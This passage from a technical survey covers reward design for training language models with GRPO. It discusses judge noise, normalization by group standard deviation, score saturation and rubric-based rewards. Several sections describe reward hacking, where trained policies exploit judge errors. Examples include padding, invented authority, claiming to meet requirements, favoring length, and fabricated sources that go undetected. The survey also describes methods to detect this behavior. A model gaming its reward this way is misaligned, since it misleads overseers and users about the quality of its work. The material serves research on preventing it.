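More spread did not consistently produce a better policy either. The 8-billion-parameter judge with written verdicts had about three times the spread of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, but its policy scored 0.594, while the probe's scored 0.643. The intervals overlap considerably, and each result comes from one training run, so the ranking of these two judges is uncertain.

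The comparison also favors the probes because they learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and GPT-4o then evaluated the policies. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained model on 6. This confirms that training helped, but the team did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

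The probe's time savings are clearer. Up to the checkpoint the researchers compared, judging took 2.3 hours with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 25 hours with the written verdicts. Because the judge calls ran in parallel, total training time fell by less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours.

Larger judges therefore do not always provide better rewards. A larger judge helped in ACE-RL, and the stronger judge nearly always helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Among the probes, however, agreement with GPT-4o rose steadily with size, but the policy's score peaked at 1.7 billion parameters.

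### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

An experiment on spread should derive all its rewards from one set of judgments. For example, a judge could rate every criterion from 0 to 10. One reward would use the full ratings, and another would round them to pass or fail. The judge, the criteria and any errors in the original ratings would then be the same in both runs.

Rounding increases ties but also discards information about quality, so a third reward is needed to separate the two effects. It would add small random numbers to the rounded scores, which breaks ties without adding information about which response is better. If the full ratings trained a better policy than both other rewards, the benefit would come from the information in the finer scores. If random tie-breaking worked as well as the full ratings, and both did better than rounding alone, avoiding ties would be enough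 to get the benefit.

A test of the size of the spread would need RLOO or another method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

Testing ACE-RL's claim would require four training runs, one for each combination of criteria (general or prompt-specific) and judging method (an overall score or item-by-item verdicts). In the two runs with prompt-specific criteria, both judges would see the same checklist. All four runs would use the same reward for length. Comparing them would show whether the improvement comes from the large model's criteria or from judging them one at a time.

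The texts should be long, and people should evaluate them without knowing which reward trained each policy. If a model evaluates them instead, it should not be one that wrote the criteria or supplied the training verdicts. The researchers should also test policies of different strengths, since the checklist's lead in ACE-RL was much smaller for policies that already wrote well.

Experiments need repeated training runs because the effects may be small. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, ratings led by 0.007 on average, and the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.006. An experiment would need about a dozen runs with each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.007 at the 5% significance level.

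## When differences in score are noise

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so closely bunched scores can produce the same advantages as widely spread ones. In any group with unequal scores, the squared advantages average 1. Eight stories whose scores differ by thousandths of a point therefore have the same overall weight in the update as eight that range from terrible to excellent. A small spread also makes the update more sensitive to errors in the judge's scores.

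### The chance of pushing a good story the right way

Suppose each story's score is its true quality plus an error, R_i = q_i + e_i. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation τ. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality in a group of G stories, and take a story whose quality is s above the group's mean. It deserves a positive advantage. Its score differs from the group's mean score by

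R_i − mean(R) = s + (e_i − mean(e))

The mean error contains 1/G of the story's own error, so the variance of the error term is

τ² × [(1 − 1/G)² + (G − 1)/G²] = τ² × (1 − 1/G)

The advantage is positive when the error term is greater than −s, which has probability

Φ(s / (τ × √(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses groups of 8 and a judge error of 0.05. The last column gives the typical size (root mean square) of R_i − mean(R), the advantage without the division. Under GRPO, this size is 1 in every row.

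| True spread | Chance of a positive advantage | Share of score variance due to quality | Typical advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58% | 4% | 0.048 |
| 0.02 | 67% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 53% | 0.068 |
| 0.10 | 98% | 82% | 0.110 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cannot change the sign of an advantage, so it does not affect how often training pushes the good story the wrong way. With a true spread of 0.02, this happens one time in three. GRPO still gives that group as much weight as a group with a true spread of 0.10. Without the division, its advantages would be about half as large as the other group's.

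This agrees with the earlier formula for early gains in quality, in which the reward affects those gains under GRPO only through its correlation with quality. That correlation is about 0.91 when the true spread is 0.10 and about 0.39 when the spread is 0.02. The reward's effect under GRPO therefore depends on the size of the real differences relative to the judge's errors.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same probability and expresses it in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, s²/τ². For groups of 8, it gives 86% at a ratio of 1 and 98% at a ratio of 4, which match the last two rows. A true spread of 0.02 gives a ratio of only 0.16, well below the lowest ratio the paper lists (0.5, where the probability is 78%).

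Zheng and colleagues call these figures optimistic, partly because most responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean. If true quality is also normally distributed, a randomly chosen story has a 62% chance of getting the correct sign when the true spread is 0.02 and an 85% chance when it is 0.10. They add that errors may be correlated within a group. This is not always harmful, since an error that raises every score equally cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, but a preference for longer stories does not cancel.

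### Why adding random noise does not help

A developer could widen any reward's spread by adding a random number to each score. Suppose these numbers have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the true spread is 0.02. A score's typical difference from the group mean then roughly doubles, from 0.051 to 0.106, but the chance that training pushes a response in the right direction falls from 67% to 58%.

The random numbers are uncorrelated with quality. Under RLOO, they leave the expected update unchanged but make each actual update noisier. Under GRPO, they also increase the standard deviation in the denominator, which shrinks the part of the advantage that reflects quality. Groups that used to tie now move the policy in a random direction, because GRPO scales their advantages to the same size as those of other groups. Reward variance rises and the tie rate falls, although the scores contain no new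 information about which story is better.

### How inconsistent judges are

Zheng and colleagues measured judge error on travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They prepared 60 plans of high, medium or low quality and made 55 rewrites of each that kept the facts but changed features such as the wording, the layout or the order in which the plan discussed the travelers. Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored every version from 1 to 10, and scored each original plan five times. All three ran at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next token.

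The table shows the average variances for medium- and high-quality plans. The figures in brackets are the corresponding standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Two travelers | Eight travelers |
|---|---|---|
| Same text scored again | 0.22 (0.05) | 0.42 (0.07) |
| Rewrites with the same content | 0.59 (0.09) | 1.10 (0.12) |

An error of 0.05 is therefore realistic for a judge of long texts, though too high for some. In *EvoRS*, writing scores for the same prompt had a total standard deviation of only 0.026, so the random error must have been below 0.05. It is unknown how much of the 0.026 came from differences in quality.

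Gemini gave the same text the same score every time, but changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travelers could move the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. A developer who tested this judge by repeating identical calls would find no error. Zheng and colleagues assume that a person would score all the rewrites equally, but a language model wrote some of them, so a few of the score differences may reflect real differences in quality.

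The scoring method also affected the error. For plans with eight travelers, Gemini's scores across rewrites had a variance of 1.57 when it gave one overall score, 0.82 when it rated five fixed criteria and 2.22 when it used a yes-or-no checklist. Some of the wider spread in checklist scores could therefore be noise. But when Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with each method, the fixed criteria led to slightly worse plans than the overall score despite being less noisy (6.31 against 6.50 for the travelers' satisfaction).

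### Arguments against the division

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on low-spread prompts a difficulty bias. With right-or-wrong rewards, it favors questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. Reinforcement learning methods more commonly normalize advantages over a whole batch, so every question in the batch has the same divisor.

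Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact size of this effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The update is σ times a fixed contrast between the correct and incorrect answers under GRPO, and σ² times the same contrast without the division. With one correct answer in eight, σ is 0.33, and with four it is 0.5. For equal contrasts, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large without the division. (It is smaller even under GRPO because seven of its eight advantages are small.)

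The extra weight on hard prompts can be useful. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. With a writing judge, however, the spread in scores may be low only because the judge cannot tell the stories apart, in which case the extra weight amplifies noise.

The most direct evidence for writing comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which also models a score as quality plus noise. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on scores from a reward model, removing the division raised its win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. When the model was also rewarded for variety, removing the division barely changed the creative writing result (69.7% before, 68.8% after) but raised the number of distinct answers per prompt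 from 3.35 to 5.49. Removing the division had little effect in mathematics, where the right-or-wrong rewards contain no noise.

### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for the amplification of tiny score differences in image generation. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to images generated from the same prompt. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the reward model. The researchers argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages only slows this drift, because the policy still moves towards the reward model's errors. They replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, which reduced reward hacking.

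According to their derivation, the gradient grows as the standard deviation shrinks, but this holds only if the score differences stay the same size. If they shrink in proportion, the two effects cancel and the update stays the same size. Like any forced ranking, win rates also give widely different scores to equally good images, so they help only if the judge compares images more reliably than it scores them.

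*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) shows examples in which two widely used image reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give almost the same score to different images for one prompt. Training the image generator FLUX.1 Dev with GRPO lowered its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt requested, from 0.66 to 0.54. Training with the paper's method instead raised it to 0.67. This method divides score differences by the standard deviation of the batch instead of the group, and raises them to a power above 1 so that small differences count for less. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. When training a model to write stories, the power would also increase the influence of an occasional failed story.

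The same arithmetic applies to text because it depends only on the scores, and judges of writing can also give scores that are close together. The specific failures differ, though. The image model produced dark images because its reward model preferred them, while a writing model might exploit a preference for length or self-praise.

### When the division changes what the policy learns

Noise can make a model overconfident as well as slow its learning. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would have a strong effect in cells. The reward was the log-likelihood of the observed result, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. GRPO made the model severely overconfident, with an average calibration error of 0.29. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's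 scores, the error was 0.04, and RLOO and PPO did equally well.

This happens because dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks rare, large penalties. A similar problem could arise with reports. Suppose an honest report always scores 0.80. A report with a fabricated source scores 0.82 when the judge misses the fabrication, which happens four times in five, and 0.20 when the judge catches it. The fabricated report averages 0.70, so training should make it less likely. But in a group of these two reports, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1 four times in five and −1 otherwise, an average of +0.6. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.05.

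The division can also magnify a reward that a developer meant to be minor. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, all the attempts received the same success reward, so the small reward could dominate the advantages. The success rate fell to 1% or less whether the small reward's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. Removing only the division restored the success rate to the level reached without the extra reward. Similarly, if eight stories tie on quality, a length bonus with a weight of 0.01 can determine the whole update.

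### The case for the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation of rewards as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. They prove that when a prompt's right-or-wrong rewards have low variance, its gradient changes slowly as the policy's parameters move, so training can safely take a larger step. The division enlarges the step automatically. Their convergence bound for GRPO equals the bound without the division, multiplied by 2.5 times the average within-prompt standard deviation. The division therefore gives the better bound when that average is below 0.4. The maximum for right-or-wrong rewards is 0.5.

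The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between prompts. It leaves out sampling noise and judge error, so it doesn't resolve the objection about noisy scores. In math experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the division than without it or with normalization over the batch. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

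The division also does not correct every error in small groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that once tied groups are excluded, correct answers to hard questions still receive too small an advantage on average.

### Remedies and their costs

Dropping the division gives groups with little spread less influence. Sun and colleagues note that training then depends on the reward's scale, so large scores can make updates unstable and small ones can make learning slow. Noisy groups also still influence training. In the table above, a group with a true spread of 0.01 has advantages 43% as large as those of a group with a true spread of 0.10, because judge error adds to the spread of its scores.

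Normalizing over the batch, as *C-GRPO* does, removes the dependence on scale. But if the judge can barely separate the stories for any of the prompts in the batch, it amplifies the noise in all of them. A few prompts whose scores vary very widely can also dominate the update.

Setting a minimum for the standard deviation used as the divisor limits how much small score differences are enlarged. With a minimum of 0.05, scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 receive advantages of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead of values up to ±1.34. Another option is to discard groups whose standard deviation is below the minimum. Both options weaken or discard small real differences, and the right minimum depends on the judge's error. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, such as 0.000001 in Wang's experiments, but this is far too small to limit the enlargement.

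Averaging M independent scores for each story divides the error variance by M. With a true spread of 0.02 and an error of 0.05, four scores per story raise the chance that training pushes a story's probability in the right direction from 67% to 80%, and 25 scores raise it to 98%. With 25 scores per story, the judge would have to read 600,000 words instead of 24,000 for eight stories of 3,000 words.

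Averaging scores does not remove a consistent bias, as Zheng and colleagues point out. It also doesn't help if the judge returns the same score every time, as Gemini did and as ordinary reward models do. A developer could vary the presentation instead, for example by changing the order of the criteria. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang and colleagues, can produce several different scores for one response. Averaging them gives a more precise estimate of the response's mean score but does not remove errors that the model learned from its training data.

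A cheaper option is to use the judge's probabilities for all possible scores instead of the one score it writes:

expected score = Σ score × probability of that score

Suppose a judge gives one story a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. If the judge writes no reasoning first, the average of many randomly sampled scores would approach the expected score, which takes only one call to compute.

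*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the expected value of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the most probable judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. With expected values, judges were more accurate without reasoning first in 30 of 40 comparisons. When a judge does reason first, the expected score averages over the possible final numbers but not over the different arguments the judge might have written.

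Reasoning also adds computation to each judgment. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced this computation for images by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the score probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter reasoning judge without writing any reasoning. The small model agreed with human preferences 88.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the large one.

Expected scores require access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. They also replace most exact ties with small differences. These differences give the policy a useful signal if they reflect quality. If they are noise, a group that would have had no effect instead produces a full-sized update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

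## Does the spread of scores last as the model improves?

A reward that separates a policy's responses at the start of training may stop doing so later, as the policy learns to score well on it. Scores then crowd near the top of the scale, which is called saturation. Saturation produces more ties and makes the remaining differences smaller relative to the judge's errors. How soon it happens depends partly on how the judge turns criteria into scores.

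### How scores drifted over 120 steps

*EvoRS* (Li et al.) scored writing responses from Qwen3-4B before and after 120 steps of reinforcement learning with RaR (Rubrics as Rewards), which keeps each prompt's criteria fixed throughout training.

| | Checklist, step 0 | Checklist, step 120 | Continuous, step 0 | Continuous, step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.645 | 0.785 |
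| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Zero-variance groups | 18.8% | 53.1% | 50.0% | 34.4% |

The mean checklist score and the mean continuous score both rose, but only the checklist scores saturated. By step 120, every response within a group received the same checklist score in more than half of the groups. The continuous scores spread out, although Li and colleagues list saturation as the typical risk of continuous scoring.

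A likely reason is that a response can't score higher on a checklist item it has already passed, while a continuous score can still rise as the writing goes from adequate to very good. But the higher pass rate explains only part of the checklist's loss of spread. The higher pass rate alone would have shrunk the standard deviation roughly in proportion to √(mean × (1 − mean)), or by about 30%. The standard deviation fell by half, so the responses probably also became more alike.

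The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 32 groups of four responses, which is the batch size in training. If so, the number of tied groups rose from 6 to 17 under the checklist, which is unlikely to be chance, and fell from 16 to 11 under continuous scoring, which could be chance. The policy also appears to have been trained on continuous scores, so the checklist saturated even though it was not the training reward. Training directly on the checklist might have saturated it sooner.

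### Revising the reward during training

EvoRS changes the reward as the policy changes. Every five steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a weakness in the reward and proposes several fixes. It can rewrite criteria, add a scoring method or change how the scores combine.

EvoRS then scores the same recent responses with the current reward and each proposed one. By default, these responses come from 12 prompts: three with low scores, three with high scores, three with widely varying scores and three chosen at random. A proposal must produce scores with a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05, and must not make any of several reliability measures much worse. EvoRS adopts the proposal that best repairs the weakness while preserving good responses' scores and the score differences within each prompt. If none is better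 than the current reward, EvoRS keeps the current one.

The writing run began with one judge giving continuous scores on general criteria. At step 5, the agent added criteria written for each prompt. At step 15, it added a penalty for long templates, unsupported precise figures and padding. This penalty multiplies the main score by a number between 0 and 1, so it cannot raise the reward. At step 50, EvoRS rejected a stricter penalty for padding because it would have narrowed the spread of scores within each prompt.

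Li and colleagues compared EvoRS with four other rewards. Of these, RLAIF uses fixed general criteria, RLER adds new criteria during training, and OpenRS compares pairs of responses using criteria written for each pair. Three language models judged the trained policies on WritingBench and on CoSER, a benchmark of multi-turn roleplay.

| Reward | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking rate | Writing: reward variance | Roleplay: quality | Roleplay: hacking rate | Roleplay: reward variance |
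|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | – | 60.9 | 6.1% | – |
| RLAIF | 56.3 | 13.8% | 0.0010 | 59.9 | 7.4% | 0.0029 |
| RaR | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.0014 | 60.0 | 8.5% | 0.0061 |
| RLER | 56.2 | 11.0% | 0.0011 | 59.6 | 9.6% | 0.0137 |
| OpenRS | 56.4 | 10.1% | – | 58.6 | 8.8% | – |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 0.0025 | 65.7 | 5.3% | 0.0063 |

For writing, the hacking rate is the share of responses that invent authority, announce that they meet the requirements, or pursue one visible criterion and neglect the rest. For roleplay, it is the share of the model's turns padded with generic drama. Every reward except EvoRS raised both rates.

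EvoRS clearly outperformed RaR in roleplay, winning on 145 of 194 dialogues. In writing, it won 502 comparisons with RaR and lost 463, a difference that could be due to chance. With the larger Qwen3-8B, training on RaR lowered roleplay quality from 64.5 to 62.0, while EvoRS raised it to 66.4. The uncertainty estimates account for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs.

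Li and colleagues also trained a policy from the start on EvoRS's final reward. Quality was 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, about the same as with RaR. When the agent could change only the criteria, quality was 56.6 in writing and 61.2 in roleplay. Both the gradual revision and the freedom to change the scoring method therefore seem to matter in roleplay. In writing, the fixed final reward produced a hacking rate of 5.4%, slightly below that of EvoRS, so a well-designed penalty may prevent most of these shortcuts without any revision during training.

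### Why variance is a poor target

In roleplay, RaR and EvoRS had almost the same reward variance, 0.0061 and 0.0063, but their policies differed in quality by 5.7 points. The highest variance, 0.0137, appears to belong to RLER, whose policy ended up worse than the untrained model. If that figure is OpenRS's instead, the highest variance still went with a poor policy, because OpenRS's did even worse than RLER's.

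The writing results seem to favor variance more, but only weakly. EvoRS had the most variance and the highest quality, yet quality differed by only 0.8 points across the policies trained with the four rewards that have variance figures. All the policies were also trained with GRPO, which cancels out the size of the spread.

A wide spread can even be a sign that training is going wrong. In the roleplay tests, 40% of the five-word sequences in the RLER policy's dialogues were repetitions, compared with 23% for the untrained model and 12% for EvoRS. If some responses are repetitive and others are not, their scores will differ widely, but the policy will learn little about good roleplay.

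Agreement with independent judgments is more informative. Three language models ranked the responses in 480 groups without seeing the rewards. At most checkpoints, EvoRS's rewards matched these rankings more often than the other rewards did. The three models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs. In a check of 20 groups, their combined ranking matched human rankings on 71% of pairs.

A variance close to zero is still a useful warning, but a higher variance is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues therefore tell the agent that reward statistics are signs of health and not objectives.

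### Writing criteria from the current responses

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) selected criteria directly by the spread of their scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. Before training, a language model used web search results to write criteria for most questions, and these initial criteria stayed in use throughout training.

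At each step, the language model reads all the policy's responses to a question and proposes further criteria. Some reward strengths that the existing criteria miss, and others penalize flaws, such as copying source text word for word to earn a better citation score. After a judge has scored the responses, the method deletes any added criterion whose scores have zero variance and keeps those with the highest standard deviations, up to a fixed number. This resembles the refinement in *Chasing the Tail*, except that here the contrasting responses come from the policy itself.

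Selecting criteria by standard deviation favors those that split the group evenly, so a criterion that rewards a rare and valuable insight can lose its place to one that rewards an ordinary feature found in half of the reports. A criterion that the judge answers at random would also tend to rank near the top. The permanent criteria limit the damage from such choices.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four long-form benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a separate comparison, a model trained without the evolving criteria averaged up to 2 points lower than one trained with them, and the gap widened as training continued. Most of the improvement probably did not depend on the evolving criteria. The comparison removed the new criteria and the selection rule together, so it did not measure how much selection by standard deviation contributed. Shao and colleagues also found that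 a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark results.

The RLER reward in the EvoRS comparison, an adaptation of this method, did no better than fixed criteria. It extended general task criteria rather than criteria based on web searches, and it trained for only 120 steps. DR Tulu's advantage took much longer to develop, in a comparison that ran for 2,500 steps.

### Raising the standard of comparison

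Another way to keep rewards apart is to compare the policy's responses with stronger and stronger references. *Writing-RL*, by Lei and colleagues, does this for long-form writing, starting with the choice of prompts. A judge scores one response from the policy and one from each of four stronger models. The learning potential of a prompt is

p = (highest score among the stronger models) − (policy's score)

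Lei and colleagues discard prompts on which all the stronger models score badly, then keep the remaining prompts with the largest p. A large p indicates room for improvement but not necessarily spread, since a policy might write eight equally weak stories for the same prompt.

The spread comes from the reward, which is 1 when a response beats the reference, 0.5 when it ties and 0 when it loses. The first reference is usually the weakest available text, at about the level of the starting policy. Each time the policy beats its reference, the next strongest text becomes the reference for that prompt.

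If ties are rare, these rewards vary most when the policy wins half of its comparisons. Switching to a stronger reference moves the policy's win rate back towards one half. This works only until the policy has beaten the final reference, and a single lucky win is enough to trigger a switch.

The full method raised the average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 84.0 to 87.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, both already fine-tuned for writing. Supervised training on reference texts instead gave 82.0 and 84.1, so exposure to better examples does not explain the gains.

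### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* (2025) leaves the reward unchanged and removes prompts that provide no signal. It was designed for tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and it keeps a group only if

0 < number of correct responses < G

The system samples more prompts until the batch is full. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, and the filter let the model reach the same performance in less time. These experiments did not involve long-form writing.

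Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, used a similar rule for long-form writing, discarding groups whose rubric scores were all identical. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 0.681 to 0.863 on WritingBench. But the model also had supervised training and saw the rubric before writing, so the filter's contribution is unclear. The RLMR results are better evidence that discarding uninformative groups helps a writing model, because they isolated the effect of filtering.

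Filtering takes more computation as scores saturate. At the tie rates of the EvoRS checklist, filling a batch of 32 useful groups would take about 39 prompts at step 0 and 68 at step 120. The policy would have to generate, and the judge score, about 73% more text at step 120 than at step 0.

Filtering also changes which prompts the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the rule for concentrating training on prompts of medium difficulty, since a small group of responses to a hard prompt often contains only failures. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with filtering improved less than the run without it.

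The rule suits mathematics better than writing. When every answer to a math problem is correct, the policy has little more to learn from it, but when eight stories all pass a checklist, some may still be much better than others. Discarding the story prompt saves computation on the update, though a more demanding checklist could recover a useful signal from it. The filter also removes only exact ties, so it keeps groups whose scores barely differ.

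### Selecting rollouts for maximum variance

In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate n rollouts in each group but train only on the subset of m whose rewards have the greatest variance. They justify this rule partly by Razin and colleagues' theory of reward variance.

They prove that the highest-variance subset of m rewards always consists of the k highest and m − k lowest, for some k. Replacing a selected reward with an unselected one further from the subset's mean on the same side cannot lower the variance, and repeating such swaps leaves only rewards from the two ends. The algorithm can therefore sort the rewards and try each k instead of checking every subset. When rewards are simply right or wrong and m is even, taking half from each end is optimal.

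On mathematics and chemistry questions, the method reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. It saves time because updating the model on many rollouts is slower than generating them in parallel. Xu and colleagues did not test long-form writing, where the savings could be smaller because the judge must still score every text, including those not used for training.

Random judge error is only a weak objection to this rule. If the true spread is 0.02 and the judge's error is 0.05, as before, the judge's scores rank two random stories correctly about 62% of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight stories, this rises to about 78%, because a larger gap in scores is less likely to come from error alone.

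Outliers are a greater problem. In the earlier group, six stories scored 0.8, one scored 0.6 and a failed one scored 0. The four rewards with the greatest variance are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so the rule keeps the failed story and discards the 0.6 story, the only one that could teach the policy to prefer a good complete story over a weaker one. The rule would also usually keep high scores that result from reward hacking.

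*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses spread at a coarser level, giving more weight to categories of prompts whose responses differ widely on the criteria that currently matter most. It also shifts weight towards criteria on which the policy is improving reliably. For Qwen3-8B, the creative writing score was 69.9 before training, 72.2 with fixed equal weights and 74.0 with SPARD. SPARD measures reliable improvement as the change in the mean score minus a multiple of the change in the standard deviation. A criterion can therefore gain weight because its scores are bunching together, which also happens when a criterion saturates.

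### When scores rise and quality falls

Even if scores stay spread out, they may stop reflecting quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes: a judge that wrongly marks criteria as met, and a rubric that omits important aspects of quality. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the judge's verdicts.

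Among criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The judge's common errors included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and inferring a claim that the answer never made.

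The average training reward kept rising, so it did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

A developer can detect such a divergence by scoring some responses with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family and tracks the gap between the two scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can identify when the policy starts to exploit them.

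Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probable those same responses are when the policy can't see the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores.

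A better judge did not solve the second problem. With the rubric, the three strong models chose the answers of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

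About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the second kind fell slightly. Since most criteria remained unmet, saturation is unlikely to explain the loss of quality.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria, which lets an answer that omits an essential instruction make up the lost points with less important advice. When Qwen3-4B was trained on such a reward for medical questions, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer is appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

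The trained answers were about four times as long, but cutting them by 42% did not restore appropriateness. Requiring answers to meet groups of the same criteria jointly, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The incentive was also visible before training, when adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

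The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five dimensions, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding on follow-up care. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised the rubric score to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, though appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

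Grouping criteria also changes the spread. Suppose a checklist has 12 independent criteria and the policy meets each one 95% of the time. Averaging the criteria gives scores with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Grouping them into three all-or-nothing dimensions of four criteria each gives a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the reward saturates later. But if a weak policy meets each criterion only 30% of the time, the grouped criteria would give every response a zero in about 82% of groups of eight responses. A developer could therefore start with separate criteria and group them once the policy meets most of them.

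The decline in medicine did not extend to writing. When two language models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model 66% and 94% of the time in medicine, but only 0% and 1% of the time in writing. Training on the weighted sum raised the WritingBench score from 49.2 to 64.6, and ProRubric raised it to 67.1. The EvoRS results suggest that writing models can still learn bad habits as their scores improve, since training with RaR raised writing quality but almost doubled the hacking rate.
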